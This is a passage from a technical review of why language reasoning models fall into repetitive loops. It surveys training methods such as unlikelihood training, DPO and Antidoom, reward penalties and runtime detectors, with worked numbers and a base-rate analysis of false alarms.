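Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, credit Welleck and colleagues with an early objective of this kind, known as unlikelihood training, which dates from 2019. Ordinary training minimises −log p(x), where x is the token that comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for a set C of unwanted tokens:

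L = −log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), where the sum runs over each token c in C

In the simplest version, C contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except x. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. A token in C with a probability of 1% adds 0.01α to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69α, and at 99% it adds 4.6α, so the penalty is largest when the model is almost certain to repeat a token.

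This version has the same weakness as a repetition penalty, because a long text has to reuse most of its words. A second version lets the model write a continuation and penalises only the tokens in sequences it repeats. Most later methods also train on loops that the model itself produced.

### Rejecting whole answers

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, describes how the company trained a small reasoning model that runs on a phone. Supervised fine-tuning did not stop it from looping, so Liquid AI added a stage of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

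For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote six answers, five with random sampling and one with greedy decoding. Another language model scored them, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its score. If none looped, the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one.

Liquid AI used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

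L = −log σ(β(m_c − m_r)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here m_c is the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen answer has become since this training began, and m_r is the same quantity for the rejected answer. β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as m_c rises relative to m_r, which can happen even if both answers become less probable. Paech and colleagues list this among DPO's known failures.

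After each training stage, Liquid AI measured the loop rate on a set of representative prompts. The first stage in the table, mid-training, is a late phase of pre-training, and its data already included chains of thought.

| Stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning barely changed the rate of looping. Preference training removed about 71% of the remaining loops, and reinforcement learning removed about 92% of the rest. Liquid AI reports no run of preference training without the rule about looping answers, so the table does not isolate that rule's effect. The last stage combined a penalty for repetition with rewards for correct answers, and the final model merges many separately trained versions.

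### Correcting the token that starts a loop

A looping answer may contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning before the loop, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, trains the model only at the position where the repetition begins.

In the earlier example, a model adding up a bill writes "Wait, let me add the numbers again" eight times. The first copy may be a sensible check. The trouble starts with the second, so Antidoom targets the second "Wait". It works in five steps:

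1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature.
2. A detector looks for sections that repeat at least four times.
3. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token.
4. The tokens that the model ranked highest at that same point become the chosen ones, up to a maximum of 20, after a filter has removed very short fragments and punctuation.
5. The model trains on that one position, with all the text before it as context.

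Before the last step, Liquid AI balances the examples so that a few common tokens do not dominate. In an early checkpoint (a saved version) of LFM2.5-2.6B, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, "the" began 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2%, "Wait" 2.6% and "But" 2.5%. Hesitation words therefore began only a small share of the loops, and Liquid AI warns that suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning.

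The loss comes from Paech and colleagues, who designed it to remove overused phrases. (Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.) *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models whose developers also used Antidoom, gives exact settings. For each of the n chosen tokens, Δ is its score minus the score of the rejected token, and the main part of the loss is

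L = (1/n) Σ w log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)), where w = (2 − Δ)/2, kept between 0 and 1

If "Wait" has a score of 10 and the alternative "The" has 8.5, then Δ is −1.5, w is 1, and "The" contributes about 3.5 to the sum. If training raises Δ to 1, w drops to 0.5 and the contribution to about 0.7. Once "The" leads by 2, it contributes nothing, and training stops widening the gap between the two tokens' scores.

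A second part of the loss limits how much token scores change. The scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to 0.5 without adding to the loss, but any change to another token's score adds to it. This part compares scores rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to one. Making "Wait" less probable automatically makes all other tokens more probable, so a penalty on changed probabilities would also penalize changes to tokens that have nothing to do with the loop.

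Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to avoid overused phrases, using DPO and their own method on the same training pairs. Their method removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original, while DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. The experiment did not test loops, but training a model not to loop carries the same risk of damaging it by suppressing tokens it strongly favours.

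### What Antidoom achieved

The loop rate of the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on a mix of prompts that require a lot of reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, an open model known for looping, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding. For the LFM checkpoint, collecting 20,000 training pairs took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on a single processor.

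Benchmark scores rose in both models. Liquid AI attributes the LFM gain entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training data contain no new mathematics or code. This is plausible because an answer that loops until it hits the length limit scores nothing. But training a model to choose other tokens at thousands of difficult points might also lead it to better approaches.

Temperature also affected scores differently after Antidoom. Before it, a higher temperature reduced loops and raised the LFM checkpoint's scores. Afterwards, both models scored best near greedy decoding and lost accuracy as the temperature approached 1.0. Liquid AI concludes that higher temperatures may have seemed to help reasoning mainly because they prevented loops. This supports the earlier explanation of why Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about temperature and accuracy.

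Liquid AI stops this training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of cases, which typically lowers loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. The low target makes sense when each example has many alternatives. If 7 out of 20 alternatives outrank the rejected token "Wait", greedy decoding already picks something else, and pushing up the other 13 changes the model further for little benefit.

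One round of training may also be too few. Once the model stops looping at one point, it can reach another point where a different token starts a loop. Liquid AI found that further rounds helped to remove these new loops.

### The same method on larger models

Liquid AI reported results only for models with 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. *Jais 3* extends the evidence to six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Each model generated its own looping answers, and all six used the same loss and optimiser settings. The developers used a fixed rule to reduce the sampling weight of examples with common rejected tokens. For a token 100 times as frequent as the median, they cut the weight to about a quarter of normal, so the token still appeared often but no longer dominated.

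They then tested every checkpoint on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives average loop rates.

| Parameters | Before supervised fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After Antidoom | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
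| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Antidoom reduced looping in every model, but by the smallest proportion in the largest one. It also nearly removed the effect of temperature on looping. Before Antidoom, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of its answers at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterward, it looped in 1.1% to 1.9% of its answers at all three temperatures tested, and the rate rose slightly with temperature.

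These results show that the method can work on a very large model, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of loops. The developers used the same detector to find training examples and to measure success, so a model that had learned to rephrase its repetitions would have passed. The test prompts also came from the same public collections as the training prompts. They were mostly code, chat and ordinary mathematics, which pose a different challenge from the long calculations that made Claude and Gemini loop on LoopBench.

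### Why a reward for the answer is a weak signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more probable. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and gives answer i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

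All the tokens in an answer share this value. A positive advantage makes them more probable and a negative one makes them less so.

Of four answers to one problem, suppose one is correct, one is wrong after normal reasoning, and two loop until the software cuts them off. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training therefore penalizes a loop no more than an ordinary mistake. In a looping answer, the useful steps before the loop get the same −0.58 as the token that began it. If all four answers looped, the rewards would be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. This is most likely on a model's hardest problems, where many models loop most.

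GRPO also averages the update over the length of each answer. A token in a 16,000-token loop therefore has one-sixteenth the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this averaging and produces shorter incorrect answers.

### Answers that reach the length limit

During training, the software cuts off any answer that reaches a set length. Some of these answers are loops, but others are sound solutions that needed more tokens. Penalising them all would discourage long reasoning, so some developers leave all cut-off answers out of the update. But a loop that never ends always reaches the limit, so this also removes the training signal against the worst loops.

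*DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open reinforcement learning system by Yu and colleagues, describes both this filter and a graded penalty. The penalty leaves answers of up to 16,384 tokens alone. Over the next 4,096 tokens it grows steadily from 0 to 1:

penalty = (length − 16,384) / 4,096

An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5. The penalty restores some incentive to finish, but it is the same for a loop and an almost complete proof of equal length.

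Liquid AI lists filtering out overlong answers among the techniques it used to train LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. Where it applied this filter, the model could not learn from loops that reached the length limit. The model's loop rate still fell to 0.36%, so a model can evidently learn to avoid loops without being directly penalized for every endless one.

The Jais 3 developers kept cut-off answers in the update. In mathematics and code, a cut-off answer scores zero. In instruction-following tasks, it can score at most −0.25, and a severely repetitive answer at most −0.5. But the scoring program checks only the final answer. If a model loops in its chain of thought until it reaches the limit, it writes no answer and receives the score for an empty one, which is zero. In these tasks, a loop in the reasoning therefore scores higher than a loop in the answer.

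*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits length only on problems that a model solves in every one of its sampled answers, rather than penalizing length in general. It cuts off any answer that runs more than three standard deviations past the average length for that problem, then scores the shortened answer again. If the answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, the cutoff is 3,500 tokens, and an answer that has not stated its result by then loses its reward.

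With a 4,000-token limit during training, this method shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average answer on AIME 2024 from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The model loops heavily at low temperatures, so some of the reduction may have come from less looping, but Wu and colleagues measured only length and accuracy. The rule for outliers has no effect on problems where at least one answer failed, including any where an answer looped until the end.

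### Penalties for repetition

A reward can also penalise repetition itself. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) calculates what share of the word sequences in an answer are repeats, and reduces the reward if that share exceeds a threshold. The penalty is meant to steer small reasoning models away from repetitive text early in training, which is also when Liquid AI applied its penalty.

The share of four-token sequences that are repeats depends heavily on the rest of the answer. Eight copies of "Wait, let me add the numbers again" contain 69 such sequences, of which 9 are distinct, so 87% are repeats. In a 2,000-token answer with no other repetition, the same copies would bring the share to only 3%. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many normal solutions.

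*Jais 3* bases its repetition penalty on the largest of four measurements: the frequency of the most common word, repeated sequences, duplicate sentences, and how well the text compresses. It squares that value and multiplies it by 0.4. Mild repetition therefore adds little penalty, with a value of 0.3 giving 0.036 and a value of 0.9 giving 0.32. The penalty does not apply to repetition requested in the prompt.

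None of these measurements would reliably catch a semantic loop, but a second language model can read the reasoning and judge whether it is circular. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the reward falls by 0.3 if the judge flags circular reasoning and the model being trained doesn't reach the correct answer. The reward falls by another 0.5 if the answer isn't in the required format, but it can't go below zero. A model that loops endlessly never gives a formatted answer, so if its partial credit is 0.5 or less, its reward is zero with or without the loop penalty. The penalty therefore mostly affects models that loop for a while and then finish.

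### Rewarding parts of an answer

More precise rewards are designed to separate useful reasoning from what follows it. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe DASH, a method that checks each provisional answer a model states along the way against the correct answer already in the training data.

Suppose the correct answer is 42, and a model reaches 42, reconsiders and finishes with 36. GRPO would discourage every token equally. DASH gives the reasoning that led to 42 a weak positive signal and discourages the reasoning between 42 and 36, with a penalty that grows towards the end. If the model states 42 several times in a row, each confirmation gets less credit than the last, so training does not encourage endless rechecking.

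The researchers tested DASH mainly on a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.1% after training with Dr. GRPO alone and 59.5% when they added DASH. Answers stayed almost the same length, but the model abandoned an approach 41% less often. According to the paper's conclusion, DASH achieved the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but in its results Dr. GRPO scored 50.3% without DASH and 47.5% with it.

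Lee and colleagues do not report a loop rate. If a model never states the correct answer, their method, DASH, ignores everything before the model's first provisional answer. A model that starts looping early and never states any answer therefore provides no training signal.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to measuring loops. Scoring each step separately cut the looping rate on AIME 2025 to 26.5%, from 48.1% with RaR, which doesn't score steps separately. But the paper defines looping very broadly. An answer counts as looping if it contains more than 20 self-correcting phrases or repeats a step heading. Of the answers that still counted as looping under step-by-step scoring, 42.5% were correct, so many were probably long but productive.

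For agents, a program can identify a repeated step exactly. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that a penalty on each repeated tool call lowered the loop rate of an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 15.0%.

### When training makes repetition worse

The same kinds of training that remove loops can also produce them. The clearest example is in *Jais 3*, where supervised fine-tuning raised the loop rate in all six models, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%. Other models, including Qwen3.8-27B and gemma-4-31B-it, wrote many of the example answers, so the increase in the smallest Jais models fits the finding that a student model can loop more than a larger teacher. But the rate also rose in the 375-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than those two teachers. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate in LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, so the effect depends on the model or the data.

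Reinforcement learning can cause repetition by making a model too certain. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts training updates by whether they raise or lower a token's probability and whether the token was likely or unlikely. When the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, only by lowering the probability of unlikely tokens in failed answers, rewards often improved at first. Then training collapsed, and the text became confident, repetitive or generic.

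For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an update lowers the last to 1%, the others rise to about 66% and 33%, and entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.99. Thousands of such updates leave the model with few alternatives. Normal training mixes all the types of update, so the experiment identifies a possible cause but doesn't show how often it operates in practice.

Training can also spread habits from hard problems to easy ones. Wu and colleagues tracked a model's answers to problems it already solved every time. GRPO assigns zero advantage to every answer to such problems, yet the answers grew longer during training, and words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on easy and hard problems alike. They infer that the model learned to write hesitantly on hard problems and carried the habit over to easy ones. Duan and colleagues found that such words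 become unusually frequent just before a loop. The habit may therefore raise the risk of looping, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

### Answer thrashing

Claude's answer thrashing, in which the model works out one answer but writes another, is the best-documented case of circular output during training among leading closed models. Anthropic discusses it in the welfare chapter of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, alongside a study of emotion-related activity inside the model.

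*Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two examples. In one, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" when it was trying to answer 405 or 810 milliwatts. In the other, it tried to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" in a program but kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

*Can AI Models Actually Suffer?* (MKWriteshere, 2026), an article about the Opus 4.6 card, attributes the thrashing to conflicting training data. This could happen if the answer key for a problem wrongly gave 36 instead of 18. Each reward for writing 36 would make that answer more probable, while training on other problems would improve the reasoning that leads to 18. The model may then work out 18 and write 36. A wrong answer key does not explain the misremembered name in the program as easily, so there may be more than one cause.

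Thrashing is too rare in training to explain more than a small part of looping, but it suggests that noticing a mistake does not always stop a model from repeating it.

### Distress spirals in Gemma

Gemini's "I am a disgrace" loop began with escalating self-criticism. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied similar spirals in Gemma, Google's family of open models, and tried to remove them through training.

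The researchers gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected their answers over several turns. Another model rated the frustration expressed in each response from 0 to 10. After seven rejections in a row, more than 70% of Gemma-3-27B's conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some extreme responses repeated a phrase or a string of symbols, but the ratings measure emotional intensity, so these percentages don't show how often the models looped.

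Post-training seems to have made Gemma's responses more prone to frustration. When researchers had models continue responses that were still neutral, 6% of the finished Gemma model's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for the version before post-training. In the Qwen and OLMo families, post-training reduced frustration. Google has not published the details needed to identify which part of Gemma's training was responsible.

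The researchers obtained calm answers by adding reassuring messages to the puzzles and keeping only responses that scored 0 or 1. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 of these did not reduce frustration, but DPO on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle, lowered the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on factual questions and ordinary user requests, and scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks did not fall. As with LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, training worked well only when it paired good examples with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

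Retraining removed the model's expressions of distress. The researchers also found weaker signs of negative emotion inside the model, even when it processed highly frustrated text, which suggests that retraining also reduced the internal cause of those expressions. They could not retrain Gemini, so it is unknown whether the same method would have stopped its loops in 2025.

The retrained Gemma was much better at avoiding a spiral than at leaving one. The researchers had it continue responses that were already extremely frustrated, starting 200 tokens before the end. It still scored 5 or higher in 38% of cases, about as often as the version of Gemma without any later training. None of the models they tested recovered consistently.

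## Detecting and cutting off a loop while the model writes

Training makes loops rarer but doesn't rule them out, so providers also need a way to deal with a loop once it has begun. The simplest way is to limit output length. vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models on servers, has one limit for the whole output and another for the chain of thought.

An output limit caps the cost of a loop. But if the limit is 30,000 tokens and the loop starts at token 3,000, the provider still pays for 27,000 tokens of repetition, and the user waits a long time for no answer. Xie, Zhong and colleagues found in *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B often took much longer to run than the 7B version, because it filled the limit with repetition far more often. The limit also applies to long proofs as well as loops, so a provider that lowers it to save money will cut off some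 sound answers.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* tested output length as a loop detector. The rule flagged an answer only when it reached the length limit, so it would not have saved any tokens. It still scored almost perfectly on the usual measure of how well a detector separates looping answers from normal ones, because every loop in the study ran to the limit and few normal answers did.

### Matching repeated text

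vLLM can also end an answer early if the text repeats. This feature is off by default, and the operator controls it with three settings.

| Setting | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| max_pattern_size | Longest repeating block to look for, in tokens | 20 |
| min_pattern_size | Shortest repeating block to look for, in tokens | 5 |
| min_count | Number of identical blocks in a row that ends the answer | 4 |

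For each block length from 5 to 20, vLLM compares the last block of the output with the three blocks immediately before it. If all four are identical, it ends the answer.

With these settings, vLLM would have stopped the model in the earlier example after its fourth "Wait, let me add the numbers again". The model wrote that sentence eight times and then added up the bill correctly, so the detector would have prevented a right answer. A min_count of 10 would have let the model finish, but it would also let every real loop run longer.

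Because the blocks must match exactly, a small change can hide a loop. If the model switches at random between "let me add the numbers again" and "let me total the bill once more", it may never produce four identical blocks in a row. A counter has the same effect because it changes one token in every line, as in "Attempt 14 gives the wrong total" and "Attempt 15 gives the wrong total".

vLLM also misses cycles longer than its maximum block length. With a maximum of 20, it never detects a repeating passage of 200 distinct tokens. The operator can raise the maximum, but the model then has to write 800 tokens before vLLM finds four copies, or 8,000 if the passage is 2,000 tokens long.

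Exact matching can also stop legitimate output. The decimals of the square root of 99,980,001 are all zeros. If each digit is one token, vLLM would cut off a correct answer after 20 of them. The minimum block length of 5 does not prevent this, because 20 zeros also form four identical blocks of five.

Some detectors measure how much new material the text contains, so they can tolerate small changes between repetitions. *EMO* (2026), a paper on revising answers over several rounds, uses one for Llama models alongside a search for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens. Once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, the detector compares the rate of new tokens in each of the last three 200-token stretches with a 400-token baseline, and ends the answer if all three fall below 0.10. The detector caught 97% of looping answers and flagged no normal ones, but these rates come from the answers used to calibrate it,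 so it may do worse on new text. Running the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark became about 12 times faster.

*LoopGuard* also requires the repetition to persist before it intervenes. It does nothing for the first 64 tokens, waits for several consecutive steps with almost no new material, and leaves at least 32 steps between interventions. These delays prevent some false alarms from short lists and refrains, but they do not help with a semantic loop that keeps using new words.

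Catching a semantic loop requires some measure of progress. *TrigReason* (2026), which pairs a small reasoning model with a large one, counts consecutive reasoning steps that contain words such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". This takes little compute, but a model that is successfully working through a hard problem may use the same words. *NeuReasoner* (2026) instructs a second language model to look for at least three consecutive paragraphs that rewrite an equation without getting anything new from it, switch between two methods without ruling either out, restate the goal, or recheck cases already covered. The instructions exempt long derivations that make progress, but applying them during generation requires running another model to read the answer repeatedly.

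### Predicting a loop from the model's internal state

A provider can also monitor the numbers a model computes while it writes. Duan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these numbers to distinguish a statement loop from normal reasoning with more than 98% accuracy in all the models they tested. By then the repetition is already visible in the text, so they used the classifier to look for warning signs before the wording began to repeat.

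For each sentence i, the predictor averages the model's final-layer states into one list of numbers, hᵢ, and computes a score:

xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

Here w and b are values the classifier learned from looping and normal text. A score above zero suggests a loop. Single sentences are unreliable, however, so the predictor adds up the scores in a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal text, so only scores above that average raise the total. Because the total can't go below zero, a long stretch of normal reasoning doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. The researchers chose a value of p between 3 and 5 for each model.

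Suppose r is 0.2, h is 1.5 and p is 3:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, xᵢ | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Running total, Sᵢ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Sentence 2 has the highest score, but the low score after it brings the total back to zero. The alarm goes off at sentence 8, after a run of moderately high scores.

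Duan and colleagues tested the predictor on eight open reasoning models, using LoopBench answers written with greedy decoding. Depending on the model, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording began to repeat. Among the loops it caught, the average warning came 1,306 to 1,872 tokens early. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal answers. When the total did not have to stay high for several sentences, the predictor caught 72% to 86% of loops but flagged 40% to 62% of normal answers. The researchers did not try to predict numerical loops, the main kind in Claude and Gemini, because repeated digits are often part of a correct calculation.

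Roughly a quarter to a third of normal answers set off the alarm, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of the false alarm rate as low. The rate is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers set the threshold. They ran the predictor on 50 normal answers, took the highest total it reached, and multiplied that by 1.2 or more. If new normal answers resemble those 50, the chance that one exceeds even the unmultiplied maximum is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The test answers may have differed in some way, such as length. Because r is the average normal score, the total doesn't tend to fall in normal text, so a longer answer gives it more chances to drift above the threshold.

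### Why most alarms would be false

The test set contained equal numbers of looping and normal answers, but loops are rare in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the predictor caught 76% of loops and flagged 28% of normal answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers looped, a detector with those rates would catch 76 of the 100 loops and also flag 2,772 of the 9,900 normal answers. Only 76 of its 2,848 alarms, or about 1 in 37, would be real.

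In general, if a share π of answers loop, and the detector catches a share d of loops and flags a share f of normal answers, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table shows the same detector applied to 10,000 answers at different loop rates. The lowest rate, 0.29%, is the rate of statement loops for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on LoopBench with thinking on.

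| Answers that loop | Loops caught | Normal answers flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,800 | 1,400 | 73% |
| 10% | 760 | 2,520 | 23% |
| 1% | 76 | 2,772 | 2.7% |
| 0.29% | 22 | 2,792 | 0.8% |

Such a detector could waste more computation than it saves. If 1% of answers loop, each caught loop saves 25,000 tokens, and each false alarm wastes 2,000 tokens on repeated work, the detector saves 1.9 million tokens and wastes 5.5 million. At that loop rate, at least half of the alarms would be real only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.8% of normal answers.

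The same detector would be more useful on a small model attempting hard problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted the failed AIME 2025 answers in which the model repeatedly restarted from a point it had already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, this happened in 44% of failed answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 83% of those from the 1.5B version. If 44% of all answers looped, about 68% of the detector's alarms would be real. But the paper's definition covers more than statement loops, and the 44% applies only to failed answers, which a provider can't identify in advance.

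### Waiting until the loop has begun

A detector can avoid some false alarms by not trying to predict loops before they start. Xie and colleagues' system, Word Salad Chopper, waits until a model has begun to repeat itself, then cuts the answer and lets the model continue from an earlier point.

To train it, the researchers collected 1,000 chains of thought from each model and split them into chunks at blank lines. They used a separate model to compare the meaning of the chunks, and labelled a chunk as repetitive if its similarity to one of the previous 100 was at least 0.99 out of 1. They also labelled everything after the first run of consecutive repetitive chunks as repetitive. They then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the model's internal state at each blank line, which avoids comparing every chunk with all the earlier ones during generation. One prediction takes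 about 5 milliseconds, while a 7B model takes 39 to generate a single token. With an average of 32 tokens per chunk, the classifier adds about 0.4% to the running time, or almost nothing if the two computations run in parallel.

The classifier labelled 90% to 94% of chunks correctly on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding, and 78% to 94% at a temperature of 0.6. It averaged about 83% on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The system cuts an answer only after two flagged chunks in a row, or five if the chunks are shorter than ten tokens, so a single wrongly flagged chunk does not end an answer.

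The results show that repetition leaves a trace in the model's internal state that a classifier can detect, which is a narrower finding than the researchers' description of looping models as "self-aware". The trace can also take a long time to become clear. In one example, the model repeatedly wrote a question about why 6,270 + 3,737 came to 9,997 when it added the numbers in steps. The classifier's score for this repeated question was close to zero at chunk 209 and still below 0.0001 at chunk 255, but it had reached 1 by chunk 430, about 5,600 tokens later at the average chunk length.

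After a cut, the system adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and gives the model another 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Benchmark | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Length, greedy decoding | Accuracy, T = 0.6 | Length, T = 0.6 |
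|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.0% → 90.5% | −25% | 89.8% → 90.0% | −3% |
| MATH-500 | 87.6% → 86.8% | −31% | 90.8% → 90.4% | −11% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.0% → 42.4% | −54% | 43.4% → 43.4% | −14% |
| AIME 2025 | Not tested | Not tested | 37.9% → 36.3% | −20% |

The savings are large with greedy decoding, when the model loops most, and accuracy drops only slightly. A frequency penalty reduced accuracy far more, lowering the same model's score on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8% at a temperature of 0.6.

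However, accuracy hardly rose. Cutting a loop saves tokens, but the model still has to solve the problem it was stuck on, and in these tests it seldom did after the cut.

The AIME results show that cutting too early can lose correct answers. With greedy decoding, 82% of the chunks after the cutting point were repetitive, so little of value remained there. At a temperature of 0.6, only 14% were, and the model usually got out of the repetition by itself and went on reasoning. When the researchers cut its answers without letting it continue, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 29.2%, or from 91 correct answers to 70 over eight runs of 30 problems. Letting the model continue recovered most or all of those about 21 lost answers, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the full system is correct (36.3% or 37.9%).

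*Detection Is Not Early Warning* better shows what a detector can achieve at a realistic loop rate. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7, and only a few percent looped. They set each detector's threshold in advance to flag at most 5% of normal answers. People checked every test answer that reached the length limit and marked where the loop began.

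When classifiers that read the internal state of Apertus and Llama raised an alarm, the first one came before the loop more than half the time. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. For Mistral, the first alarm usually came after the loop had started. Six simpler detectors, based on length, repeated text or the model's confidence, gave early warnings little more often than random alarms would.

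These warnings give much less notice than those Duan and colleagues reported. The models and tasks differ, and so do the false alarm rates. A detector that goes off easily also tends to go off early, and some of its early warnings may be false alarms in answers that happened to loop later.

A 5% false alarm rate is a clear improvement, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. At a loop rate of 1%, even a detector that caught every loop would raise 495 false alarms for every 100 real ones. A provider could accept that if a false alarm did little harm, which depends on what the software does after an alarm.

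### What can follow an alarm

Stopping generation takes the least compute of any response to a loop. *EMO* notes that looping answers are almost always wrong, so stopping them has a negligible effect on accuracy. But the user still gets no answer, and a false alarm discards a good one. Stopping therefore suits a detector with very few false alarms, such as one that requires an exact match over hundreds of tokens.

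Duan and colleagues tried a gentler method, forcing an answer by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after a numerical pattern had repeated 20 times or a sentence three times. The models then finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 80% of numerical loops and 58% to 82% of statement loops. When the predictor triggered the instruction earlier, the range for statement loops rose to 66% to 88%. All eight models improved, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four of the 50 loops tested per model.

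The researchers did not report how many of the finished answers were correct. A model told to conclude may simply guess, and a confident guess can be worse for the user than an answer that visibly broke off.

Rewinding removes the repeated text from the model's input, so that text no longer makes further repetition more likely, but the software has to go back far enough. When Pipis and colleagues had a teacher model continue its student's text, the teacher avoided the loop from an early point but fell into it from a later one. Xie and colleagues go back only to the start of the last flagged chunk, which leaves earlier copies in place, and report that some answers looped again after the cut. They suggest repeating the procedure, or forcing an answer once the extra tokens run out.

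Resampling changes the text at the point where the loop began. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models made smaller by removing parts of them, generated 1,000 texts, found where each loop started, and replaced two tokens there with other likely ones. The share of texts dominated by a short repeated pattern fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. But this method located the starting point after the loop was complete, so a live system would have to notice the loop first and then go back.

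Switching to a different token also doesn't give the model an idea it lacks. When a small model has hesitated for several steps in a row, *TrigReason* hands the next few steps to a larger model before returning control. This addresses the cause of loops that begin at a hard step, and a false alarm uses only some extra computation. The most capable model has no larger model to take over, so a provider would have to try a different model, a tool such as a calculator, or a fresh attempt.

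For long arithmetic, a calculator is the obvious choice. A program can compute 1 ÷ 193 exactly to 250 places, while the same model is just as likely to lose its place among the digits if it tries again.

The methods that read internal states need access to the model. A provider can run them on its own closed models, but an API user can only check the returned text, stop the request and try again.

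### Why content filters do not help

Providers already filter outputs for harmful material, but a loop usually consists of harmless text, such as digits, equations or sentences like "let me try another approach". These filters also judge what a passage is about, not whether it repeats an earlier one. Even a filter that flagged "I am a disgrace" would treat the first copy the same as the 86th.

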